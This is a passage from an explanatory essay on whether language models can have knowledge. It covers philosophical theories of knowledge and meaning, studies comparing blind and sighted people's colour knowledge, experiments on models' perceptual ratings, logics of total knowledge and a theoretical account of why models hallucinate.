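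| Intellectual virtue, after Zagzebski | Believe the statement only because it aims at the truth | Not tried |
| Useful prediction, after J. L. Austin | Usually be right about the statement and its relevant consequences | Passes |

Llama-3 answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so it failed the first test. It passed the second because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation when the researchers asked for one, and mentioned that some mammals lay eggs. It passed the last because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always a good guide.

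The first test seems too harsh. People who say that mammals don't lay eggs usually mean it as a rule with exceptions, like "birds fly". The test also requires confidence in everything that follows from a statement, which no bounded system could have. The second may be too easy, since a model can produce a sound explanation that had nothing to do with its original answer. The version of Williamson's view leaves out his requirement that only truths can be known. Fierro and colleagues don't recommend the most extreme reading they consider, on which a model knows whatever it outputs.

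They also surveyed 105 people, about half philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists. 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed with the virtue definition. The two groups differed over true belief, which 52% of computer scientists accepted and 49% of philosophers rejected. The version of Williamson's view was unpopular with both groups, and 84% of philosophers rejected it.

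The groups disagreed most clearly about the models themselves:

| | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or thought the question was unclear or had no answer. Since only about 38 computer scientists took part, the gap between 34% and 31% is about one person. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. The survey appeared in 2024, so they were judging models of that time or earlier, and opinions may well have changed since. The popularity of the virtue definition makes the matter harder to settle by experiment, because Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question how to test a model for intellectual virtue. One approach they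 suggest is to trace an answer to the training data behind it, then check whether the model can tell that this data is reliable.

### Whether the task affects what a system knows

In the discussion so far, whether a system knows something has depended on the system, its history and its surroundings. Some philosophers think it also depends on what the system is trying to decide.

Jason Stanley defended this view in 2005 with an example from Keith DeRose. On a Friday afternoon, Hannah plans to go to the bank but sees a long queue. She remembers that the bank was open on a recent Saturday and decides to come back the next day. If little depends on her getting to the bank by then, people tend to say that she knows it will be open. If she will lose her house unless she deposits a cheque by Saturday evening, they hesitate to say so. Stanley concluded that she knows in the first case but not in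 the second, although her evidence is the same.

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, argues that the options available to someone can affect whether they know something, even when the stakes are low. Parveen notices her old friend Rahul across a restaurant. The light isn't perfect, but ordinarily we would say that she knows he is there. Then she plays a game in which she can win $50 by choosing one of two sentences and correctly saying whether it is true. The sentences are "Two plus two equals four" and "Rahul is in this restaurant". The only sensible choice is the arithmetic sentence. But if she knew that Rahul was there, choosing either sentence would guarantee her the $50. Weatherson concludes that she doesn't know it while she is playing.

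Weatherson's principle is that people know only what they can reasonably treat as settled in their current decision. Suppose a hospital's model has information that makes it 99% likely that a patient isn't allergic to a drug. The drug scores 90 if she isn't allergic and −500 if she is, and a slightly weaker alternative scores 88 either way. If the model treats it as settled that she isn't allergic, it will choose the drug, because 90 is more than 88. If it takes the 1% risk into account, the drug averages 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 500 = 84.1, so the alternative is better. So by this principle the model doesn't know that she isn't allergic. The same model with the same record might know it if its task were to estimate how many allergy wristbands to order.

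This makes it harder to know everything relevant to a task when mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital couldn't make one list of what its model knows and use it for every task, as it might with a textbook's contents.

The arithmetic assumes that the patient's lack of an allergy isn't already part of the model's evidence. If it were, its probability would be 100% and there would be no risk to consider. Weatherson faces the same difficulty with Parveen, who would normally count Rahul's presence among her evidence. He therefore holds that evidence also depends on interests. His example is a bet that wins one point if a proposition is true and loses 100 if it is false. If the proposition is part of a person's evidence, the bet is worth 1. If it isn't, and the rest of her evidence makes it 90% likely, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. These average −4.05, so she should decline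 the bet, and the proposition doesn't count as evidence. Weatherson admits that averaging looks arbitrary, and gives a separate argument for the result from game theory.

Critics find it strange to make knowledge depend on the stakes. A hospital could then increase its model's knowledge by making mistakes less harmful, without changing the model or giving it any information. Two copies of the model could also read the same record and reach the same conclusion, but only the copy used for the less important task would know it.

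Jessica Brown offers a simpler explanation of cases like these. A surgeon who examined a patient in the morning checks the notes before removing a kidney that afternoon. A student asks whether the surgeon doesn't already know which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she does, but she should check anyway because removing the wrong one would be terrible. If the nurse is right, high stakes change what a person must do before acting without changing what she knows. DeRose himself thinks that the standards for the word "know" vary with the conversation in which it is used, so a worried doctor and a relaxed one could describe the same model differently and both be right.

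The intuitions behind the bank example are also open to some doubt. In a study published in 2019, David Rose and colleagues gave a version of it to people in many countries and found little evidence that the stakes affected whether people attributed knowledge.

Brown's explanation seems better for a hospital. It lets the hospital say that its model knows a patient isn't allergic to a drug and still require a second check before anyone gives it to her. But the hospital then can't conclude that the model is safe to act alone just because it knows everything relevant.

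## Knowing things from data without having experienced them

The hospital's model could know, by most of these definitions, that kidney stones are extremely painful. The claim is true, thousands of patients' reports support it, and the model would have learned something different if the stones didn't hurt. Still, the model has presumably never been in pain, and a patient might reasonably feel that it doesn't know what it is talking about.

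### Acquaintance and description

In 1912 Bertrand Russell made this complaint more precise by contrasting acquaintance, or direct awareness, with knowledge by description. McGinn's *Knowledge of Things* quotes a passage in which Russell says that acquaintance doesn't depend on inference or on any knowledge of truths. A doctor knows a patient's kidney stone pain only by description, for example as "the pain that made her call an ambulance". One of Russell's own examples was Bismarck, since only Bismarck could be acquainted with himself and everyone else has to think of him through a description such as "the first Chancellor of the German Empire".

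Russell also held that a person can understand a proposition only if she is acquainted with all its constituents. A historian can still understand claims about Bismarck because she can replace his name with a description whose parts she knows from her own experience. Fumerton (1998) writes in *Knowledge by acquaintance and description* that Russell thought all knowledge of truths ultimately rests on acquaintance.

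Taken strictly, this principle implies that a text-trained system can understand very little. Describing the pain as sharp helps only someone who understands "sharp", and any description of sharpness uses words that must be understood in turn. These descriptions have to end in something the system is directly aware of, and the only obvious candidates are the tokens themselves. So the system could at most understand propositions about which words tend to follow which.

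The principle also implies that a person blind from birth couldn't understand "blood is red" in the way sighted people do. Russell could answer that she understands a closely related proposition, that blood has whatever colour people call "red". She can know that this is true and learn a great deal about the colour that fits the description.

### Learning from other people's words

Doctors learn most of their medicine from other people, not from experience. Most of those who treat kidney stones have never had one, and few have checked what the stones are made of. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony. David Hume thought people have reason to believe testimony only because experience has shown them that witnesses are usually right. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought people may trust what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Reid's view fits children better, because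 they believe their parents years before they could check whether their parents are usually right. It also fits adults, who have checked only a tiny fraction of what they have heard.

Training data is an imperfect form of testimony. When a pharmacist tells a doctor that a drug is safe, the doctor knows that this is a claim and who is responsible if it is false. Pretraining doesn't distinguish claims from other sentences, and adjusts the model's parameters in the same way to predict a pharmacology textbook, a detective novel and an advertisement for a miracle cure. A model that can distinguish these sources will predict them better, but it must still predict the text that comes next in each, which in the advertisement may well be false.

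Perhaps the text is better thought of as evidence. A detective may learn from the handwriting in a letter that the writer was in a hurry, even though the writer never mentions it. On this account, the network doesn't have to recognize anything as testimony, as long as training makes it respond reliably to what the text reveals. This seems closer to how pretraining works, and it allows a model to learn things from text that no writer stated.

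Users may be able to learn these things from the model even if it doesn't know them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils seem to come to know that humans evolved, although she doesn't believe it. Doctors might similarly gain knowledge from a model that lacks it, if they have good reason to rely on the model.

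### Mary's black-and-white room

In 1982 Frank Jackson described a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see a ripe tomato. Jackson argued that when she leaves the room and sees one herself, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

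Mary knows far more than a text-trained system, since no library contains every physical fact about colour vision. Unlike the system, she has also seen black, white and grey and felt warmth and pain, so much of what she reads describes kinds of things she has experienced.

Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. In his version, her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana. She notices at once because she knows how blue and yellow things each affect a nervous system like hers, and can tell which effect the banana has. Dennett thought Jackson's conclusion seems obvious only because people imagine that Mary knows a great deal rather than everything. If he is right, a system that doesn't know what red is like is missing some of the facts.

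David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow proposed that Mary gains abilities and no new facts. She can now recognize red by sight, remember it and imagine it. A text-trained system lacks these abilities, but engineers can supply at least the ability to recognize red. A camera with a simple classifier can pick out red tomatoes, and hardly anyone thinks the classifier experiences red. So on this view, a system might acquire part of what Mary gains without having any experiences.

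Conee objected that knowing what red is like doesn't require the ability to imagine it. Suppose Mary has no visual imagination. While she stares at the tomato, she knows what it is like to see red, even if she can't picture it once she looks away. On Conee's own account, she gains acquaintance with red, and this acquaintance is neither a fact nor an ability. If he is right, a system could know every fact about colour and still lack this acquaintance, much as someone could know every fact about Vancouver without having been there.

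Other philosophers think Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way. She already knew, in scientific terms, which brain state seeing a tomato causes. Now she has been in that state herself and can think of it as "this". This view resembles Perry's account of the shopper who realizes he is the one making a mess. It implies that a text-trained system needn't be missing any facts, but can't think about some of them the way people who have had the experience can.

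Jackson held in 1982 that the qualities Mary learns about have no effects on the physical world. On that view, knowing about them could never help anyone with tasks such as predicting what a patient will say or whether a treatment will keep her alive. Jackson later gave up his argument, partly because it is hard to see how people could come to know or talk about qualities that have no effect on them.

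### Knowing how

Lewis's reply works only if gaining an ability is different from learning a fact, as Gilbert Ryle had argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Suppose that doing anything intelligently required consulting a fact about how to do it. A surgeon who knows a thousand rules still has to pick the one that suits her patient. To pick intelligently, she would have to consult another fact about how to pick, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that intelligent action can't always come from consulting facts.

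Stanley and Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that people often use their knowledge of facts without consulting it. For example, people open doors without first telling themselves that turning the handle will work. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of moving is a way to swim. This makes it similar to knowing where to buy a newspaper, which is clearly knowledge of a fact. They also argued that knowing how doesn't require ability, because a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play the piano.

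The obvious objection is that someone can watch a swimmer, learn that *that* is a way to swim, and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answered that a person who knows how to swim thinks of this way of moving in a practical manner, and the spectator doesn't. Critics suspect that thinking of it in a practical manner is just having the ability to swim. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Mary's knowledge of how to imagine red is knowledge of a fact, and Lewis can't use it to show that she learns no new facts.

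A hospital robot that inserts drips can learn instructions from text, such as "lower the needle once blood appears", but not how to adjust force and angle for a particular vein. It could learn those adjustments from practice or from recordings of nurses' movements. Stanley and Williamson would count this as learning facts and Ryle would not, but the robot needs to learn the adjustments either way.

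### Whether text alone can supply meaning

The discussion so far assumes that a text-trained system's words mean something. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols that the learner didn't understand. He proposed connecting some basic words to the ability to sort things by perception. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes could then learn the word "zebra" from a sentence describing it as a striped horse.

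Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict their replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

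Modern chatbots can give sensible advice about bears because many people have written about bears, whereas the octopus had seen the messages of only two people. This answers the prediction that the imitation will break down, at least for well-documented emergencies, but not the claim about meaning. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the argument depends on defining meaning as a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. Other theories define a word's meaning by its relations to other words, or by the inferences it supports, such as the inference from "this is a dog" to "this is an animal". A text-trained model might have meanings of this kind, though Freire and colleagues doubt that its processing resembles the inferences these theories describe.

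In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) reply to the octopus argument while still requiring that words be connected to the world. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke observed that a man who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can still refer to Feynman, because he got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to Feynman. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the letters would refer to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text has the same kind of history as Feynman's name, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

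A model may differ from the man, because he intends to use "Feynman" as others do, and a model may have no such intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that philosophers developed these theories for human speakers, and should remove the features that only humans have before applying the theories to machines.

The externalist reply seems right about reference, but reference requires very little knowledge. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. A model's word "red" could likewise refer to red even if the model knew almost nothing about the colour.

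### What people blind from birth know about colour

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted people reason about colour in similar ways. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to give yellow as the colour of a banana, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. They also made similar inferences about invented objects, whose colours nobody could have told them. These results are nearly the opposite of what John Locke's followers believed, which was that someone born blind could memorize facts about colours but never understand them. Their evidence was people like the blind man Locke described, who announced after much study that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

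*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), an earlier study from the same laboratory, compared what 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people, of 20 and 35, knew about how animals look. Blind and sighted participants largely agreed about size, shape and texture, but disagreed most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Their errors suggested that they had instead inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

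*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a published reply, gives the main objection in its title. People may seldom describe a colour accurately in passing, even if it is easy to describe. If so, the poor results for colour don't show that blind people weren't learning from language.

Blind people seem to make little use of some facts they know when they group things. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but didn't use colour when sorting them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

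A learner can pick up associations between colours and qualities such as heat or ripeness without anyone stating them. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, Van Paridon and Lupyan reanalysed ratings of nine colours by 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, on 17 scales such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The two groups gave very similar ratings, although the blind people differed more from one another. A simple program predicted both groups' ratings to some extent after learning only which words occur near each other in fiction.

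Van Paridon and Lupyan then removed sentences from the fiction to find out where the program had got this information. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour and a word from one of the scales, such as "his lips were blue with cold", made no measurable difference to the program's predictions. The predictions got much worse when they removed sentences containing any of 242 linking words, such as "ice" for blue and cold or "banana" for yellow and ripe. One of the sentences that most moved "blue" towards "cold" was about the smell of cold seaside air and didn't mention a colour.

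These results count heavily against Russell's principle, at least for colour. But people born blind have touched ice and eaten bananas, so the results don't show what a learner could know if it had experienced nothing.

### Colours and sounds recovered from text

Language models that have learned only from text provide a more extreme test. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured how similar a model's activations were for each pair of 18 common colour words. They compared these similarities with distances in a standard colour space, where colours that look alike to people are close together. The two rankings agreed better than chance but not closely, with a highest correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agreement disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

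They also fitted a linear map from the activations to positions in the colour space. It accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation among colours, even after they subtracted what the same kind of map achieved with shuffled colours. Maps fitted to simple counts of neighbouring words did almost as well, so this result is not as strong as it sounds.

Two years later, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) got much closer agreement in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They gave GPT models written specifications of two stimuli, along with three examples of human ratings, and asked how similar the two stimuli were. They then compared the average of ten answers for each pair with people's judgments.

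| What the model compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Tastes | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sounds of instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

Low figures don't always mean the models did badly. When Marjieh and colleagues split the human participants into two halves, their ratings correlated at only 0.46 for consonants, so the model did about as well as another group of people would have. For pitch, the models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

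The highest figures may slightly overstate what the models know. The colours were given as hex codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light, so a model could partly succeed by comparing the digits. Numbers can also describe pitch and loudness, but no simple number describes the taste of quinine or the sound of an oboe.

A learner also couldn't tell which point on the colour wheel was red if it knew only how similar every two colours were. Turning the wheel halfway round changes every colour but leaves the similarities much as they were. The mathematician Max Newman made a general version of this objection to Russell in 1928, when Russell was arguing that people learn only about the structure of the world from physics.

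Text can supply the missing connection if it includes measurements. Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 the hex codes of 330 colour samples and asked it to choose a name for each from a list of 15. Its choices overlapped substantially with people's, though it used "turquoise" too often. When they asked in Russian, it distinguished light blue from darker blue, as Russian speakers do. A model can therefore name a colour it has never seen if it is given a measurement of that colour.

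### Flowers without smell or touch

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, found a clear weakness in what models learn about the body. It used about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings measured how pleasant or how abstract a word's meaning is, among other things. Others measured how much people experience a thing, such as a flower, by smelling it or through actions of the hands or legs. Four models rated the words under nearly the same instructions as the people.

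Xu and colleagues then tested whether agreement between a model and individual people was lower than agreement among those people. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it was lower.

| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

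One explanation for the poor ratings is that people seldom write about which muscles they use. Another is that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Both predict poor ratings, so the experiment can't show which is right. It also measures whether a model can estimate what people report about their experience, which doesn't require having the experience, just as someone who had lost her sense of smell could still rate the smell of flowers accurately.

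GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that they improved most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on scales connected with vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that the correlation with people's ratings of how much they experience things by sight was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. Scores for touch improved too, perhaps because people can often touch the things they see.

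It is less certain that the images caused this. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. In the experiment by Marjieh and colleagues, GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, which it could hardly have learned from pictures. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 matched people better than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was newer and had also trained on images.

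*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) further weakens the case for images. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than random, even though the model accepts images. The researchers then trained it a little further on human ratings of other words. Across all the senses and movements, the match between the model's pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, so the model hadn't just memorized answers for English words.

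Wu and colleagues trained the model on human ratings without giving it any sensory input. The resulting improvement suggests that much of the gap came from missing or badly organized information rather than a lack of experience. However, the improvement was narrow. Training on the same subject in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings.

Models may also have such information without including it in their answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, for which people tend to mention feelings, bodily sensations and social situations. The models' lists differed consistently from people's, but the gap was smaller when the models only had to give ratings. The paper also found features inside Google's Gemma models that corresponded to sensation, inner states and social life.

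### Instrumental knowledge

*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) proposes that language models have instrumental knowledge. A system with instrumental knowledge can perform a wide range of tasks because it has learned to infer from a prompt what kind of task it faces. Worldly knowledge also requires a world model whose structure matches the things it represents. For example, a person can work out from how objects move that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

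Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 the same question ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten. They suggest that it was comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases. A current model would probably get both versions right.

The two kinds of knowledge can overlap. Yildirim and Paul take the Othello network as evidence that prediction can produce some worldly knowledge, but they warn that even the internet may not hold enough text for a model to learn larger worlds in the same way. They expect most language models to have only partial worldly knowledge. Partial knowledge is often enough, because many tasks need only a rough model of the world and a detailed one takes a lot of computation to run.

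Critics object even to the limited term. Freire and colleagues report that Mariel Goddu and other cognitive scientists deny that language models know anything, and call it misguided and dangerous to say otherwise, because people will then overestimate what the models can do. Their worry about how people hear the word is fair, but Yildirim and Paul's distinction gives more guidance about where a model will fail than a flat denial of knowledge does. It would lead a user to check for failures like GPT-4's with spheres and cubes.

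### What different tasks require

How much a lack of experience matters depends on the job. Suppose the hospital considers four uses for a model that has trained only on text:

| What the task needs | Example | What text can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about how things are related | Explaining why liver disease turns the skin yellow | Nearly all of it, if people have written about the subject |
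| Telling things apart by sense | Noticing that this patient's skin is yellow | The general facts, but not the patient's colour, which takes a camera or someone's report |
| Skill | Inserting a drip | Instructions, but not the fine control |
| What an experience is like | Telling a patient how a kidney stone feels | Descriptions, comparisons and ratings |

A model explaining jaundice is in much the same position as a doctor blind from birth. Noticing jaundice requires measuring color, and a network connected to a camera might do this better than a doctor, whether or not it experiences yellow. Neither task seems to require anything Mary lacked in her room.

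The last row is harder to judge. A model trained on thousands of patients' accounts of kidney stones can output the facts that the pain comes in waves and that many women rate it as worse than childbirth. A doctor who has had one kidney stone knows how the pain feels, but has only one case to generalize from. The thousands of accounts are probably more useful for choosing a dose of painkiller.

Some choices depend on how an experience will feel to one particular person. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that some experiences are so new to a person, and change her so much, that she can't judge in advance what they would be worth to her. A person deaf from birth who is considering an implant that would let her hear is in roughly this position. A model could use other patients' reports to predict whether she will be glad of the operation. It wouldn't know what hearing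 will be like for her, and she doesn't know that before the operation either.

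## Telling whether anything relevant is missing

The deaf patient considering an implant knows that she doesn't know what hearing is like, but other gaps are harder to notice. Suppose another patient's record lists two allergies, to penicillin and latex. If she has no others, a system that has read the record knows all her allergies. But it may not know that the list is complete, because the record would look the same if she had a third allergy that nobody had found.

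A system can know everything relevant to a task without knowing that it does. For example, it may know that a patient is allergic to penicillin and latex, but those two facts don't imply that she has no other allergies. The system needs separate evidence for that, such as a note that a doctor tested her for every drug and material the hospital uses.

The philosopher Robert Bass uses a similar point to argue that nobody could be omniscient. He imagines Todd, who supposedly knows every fact, and "hiders", beings that can conceal their existence perfectly from everyone else. Everything would seem the same to Todd whether or not a hider existed. So unless he knows that hiders are impossible, he doesn't know that there are none, and he isn't omniscient. Bass accepts that he hasn't shown hiders to be possible in the strictest sense. Someone who thinks knowledge requires only a reliable or safe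 belief could also reply that Todd knows there are no hiders if none could easily have existed. That reply helps a hospital less, because unrecorded allergies are common.

### Treating a list as complete

Databases often get around this problem by assuming that their lists are complete. Suppose an airline serves 100 airports and flies directly on 600 of the 9,900 possible routes. A traveller who finds no flight from Oslo to Lima in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. In ordinary logic this doesn't follow unless the airline adds 9,300 sentences about the routes it doesn't fly. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described a rule that replaces them all, the closed-world assumption:

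*If the database doesn't imply that a basic fact is true, treat it as false.*

A basic fact, such as "there is a direct flight from Oslo to Lima", contains no "and", "or" or "not". New information can overturn a conclusion, as with the default rules that logicians developed for the frame problem.

The assumption fails when the list is incomplete. If the printer leaves out a page with 50 routes, the rule produces 50 false conclusions, and nothing distinguishes them from the 9,300 true ones. It can also fail when every statement in the database is true. Suppose the airline announces a new flight from Oslo to either Lima or Quito but hasn't decided which. The database doesn't imply that there is a flight to Lima, or that there is one to Quito, so the rule treats both as false, which contradicts the announcement.

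Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, developed a logic in 1990 for the phrase "all I know". Like Hintikka's model, it represents knowledge by the situations an agent has ruled out. If the only questions are whether a patient is allergic to penicillin and whether she is allergic to latex, there are four possible situations. A system that knows she is allergic to penicillin has ruled out the two situations in which she isn't. If it also knows whether she is allergic to latex, it has ruled out a third. "All the system knows is that she is allergic to penicillin" means that it has ruled out only the first two, so it doesn't know whether she is allergic to latex. Under the closed-world assumption, the system would instead conclude that she isn't.

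Levesque's logic can also express the closed-world assumption as an explicit premise: "If I don't know of a latex allergy, she doesn't have one." A system given only this premise and the information about penicillin will conclude that she isn't allergic to latex. The conclusion is still false if the record omits a latex allergy, but the hospital can see the premise and ask whether its records justify it.

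Pratt-Hartmann, in *Conditionalization and Total Knowledge*, explains why an agent may need to take its total knowledge into account. In a well-known puzzle, a game-show prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks the first door, and the host, who never reveals the prize, opens the second and shows that it is empty. If the contestant updates only on the fact that the prize isn't behind the second door, the other two doors each have a 50% chance. But he also knows how he learned this. The host had a 50% chance of opening the second door if the prize was behind the first, and the same chance if it wasn't. The probability that the prize is behind the first door is therefore still

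(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/3

The third door now has a 2/3 chance, so he should switch. Similarly, a record that doesn't mention latex is better evidence that a patient has no latex allergy if the system knows a nurse asked her about it.

Statements about what an agent knows usually reveal little about what it doesn't know. Pratt-Hartmann therefore defines an operator, TK, where TK*ψ* means "my total knowledge is *ψ*". This is true when the agent knows *ψ* and knows nothing about the world that doesn't follow from its knowing *ψ*. He proves that TK*ψ* determines exactly which sentences in the agent's language the agent knows.

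This includes sentences about the agent's own ignorance, which makes the result surprising. Pratt-Hartmann describes two agents who know exactly the same sentences about the world, although only one knows that there is a case it hasn't identified. His example needs infinitely many individuals. He shows that two agents can't differ in this way if a single sentence gives the total knowledge of both.

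Neither logic can establish that an agent's knowledge covers everything relevant. "My total knowledge is that she is allergic to penicillin" could be true of a system even if the patient has four other allergies. Pratt-Hartmann's operator also applies only to sentences in the agent's language, so if that language has no word for shellfish, TK*ψ* can't show that the agent is ignorant of a shellfish allergy. In that logic, an agent whose total knowledge is *ψ* automatically knows that *ψ* is its total knowledge. Language models don't have this kind of access to their own knowledge. For example, Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a classifier ranked the right answer highest even though the model never produced it.

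### What a system can know about its own gaps

A system can't keep a list of the relevant truths it doesn't know. Each entry would have the form "*p* is true and I don't know *p*", and the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 that implies nobody can know such a thing:

1. Suppose the system knows "*p* is true and I don't know *p*".
2. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them, so the system knows *p* and also knows that it doesn't know *p*.
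3. Whatever anyone knows is true, so the system doesn't know *p*, which contradicts line 2.

The sentence may well be true. For example, a doctor can know that a patient has a latex allergy and that the system doesn't know about it. But if the doctor tells the system, the sentence stops being true.

A system can still know that it doesn't know the answer to a question, such as whether the patient is allergic to latex. It can also know that it is missing something without knowing what. Suppose the laboratory reports that three of the 20 patients on a ward have an infection, and the system has identified two of them. It then knows that one of the other 18 has the infection. If it has no other evidence, it should give each a probability of one in 18. This doesn't conflict with Fitch's proof, because the system knows only that there is an infected patient it hasn't identified.

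### Calibration

Learned systems seldom receive a count like the laboratory's, but they can estimate how often they are wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The statistician Philip Dawid defined this in 1982 using weather forecasts. Among the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30%, and the same goes for every other probability. A calibrated diagnostic model might have these results:

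| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 |

Anyone who trusted these probabilities could predict that about 50 of the 350 answers would be wrong, but not which ones. The model is like the system that knows another patient on the ward is infected.

Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. At the clinic where a fifth of patients are ill, a system that gave every patient a 20% chance of illness would be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about any of them.

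### Why language models guess

When language models lack an answer, they often produce a plausible but false one, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining produces such errors and that common ways of scoring models encourage them.

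Suppose 20% of the statements about birthdays in a model's training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item drawn isn't already in a sample as the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. So about 20% of further statements about birthdays would concern people whose birthdays the model has never read. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer the missing ones. Pretraining makes a model match the statistics of its training text, and if the model states those missing birthdays as often as ordinary text does, nearly all of them will be wrong.

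Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave an earlier version of this argument. The 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can output "I don't know". For facts that follow no pattern, it proves that with at least 99% probability

*error rate* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is at one particular probability level. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and *δ* is zero, the error rate must be at least 18%. If *N* is only a million, the bound falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated learner can achieve an error rate of roughly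 *s*, so for large datasets the bound is close to the best possible.

The bound applies even if every statement in the training text is true, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program could avoid errors by answering only from a database and a calculator and saying "I don't know" to everything else. It wouldn't be calibrated in the paper's sense, because it wouldn't match the statistics of the text. Developers can move a model in this direction during post-training, so Kalai and colleagues need another explanation for why hallucinations persist.

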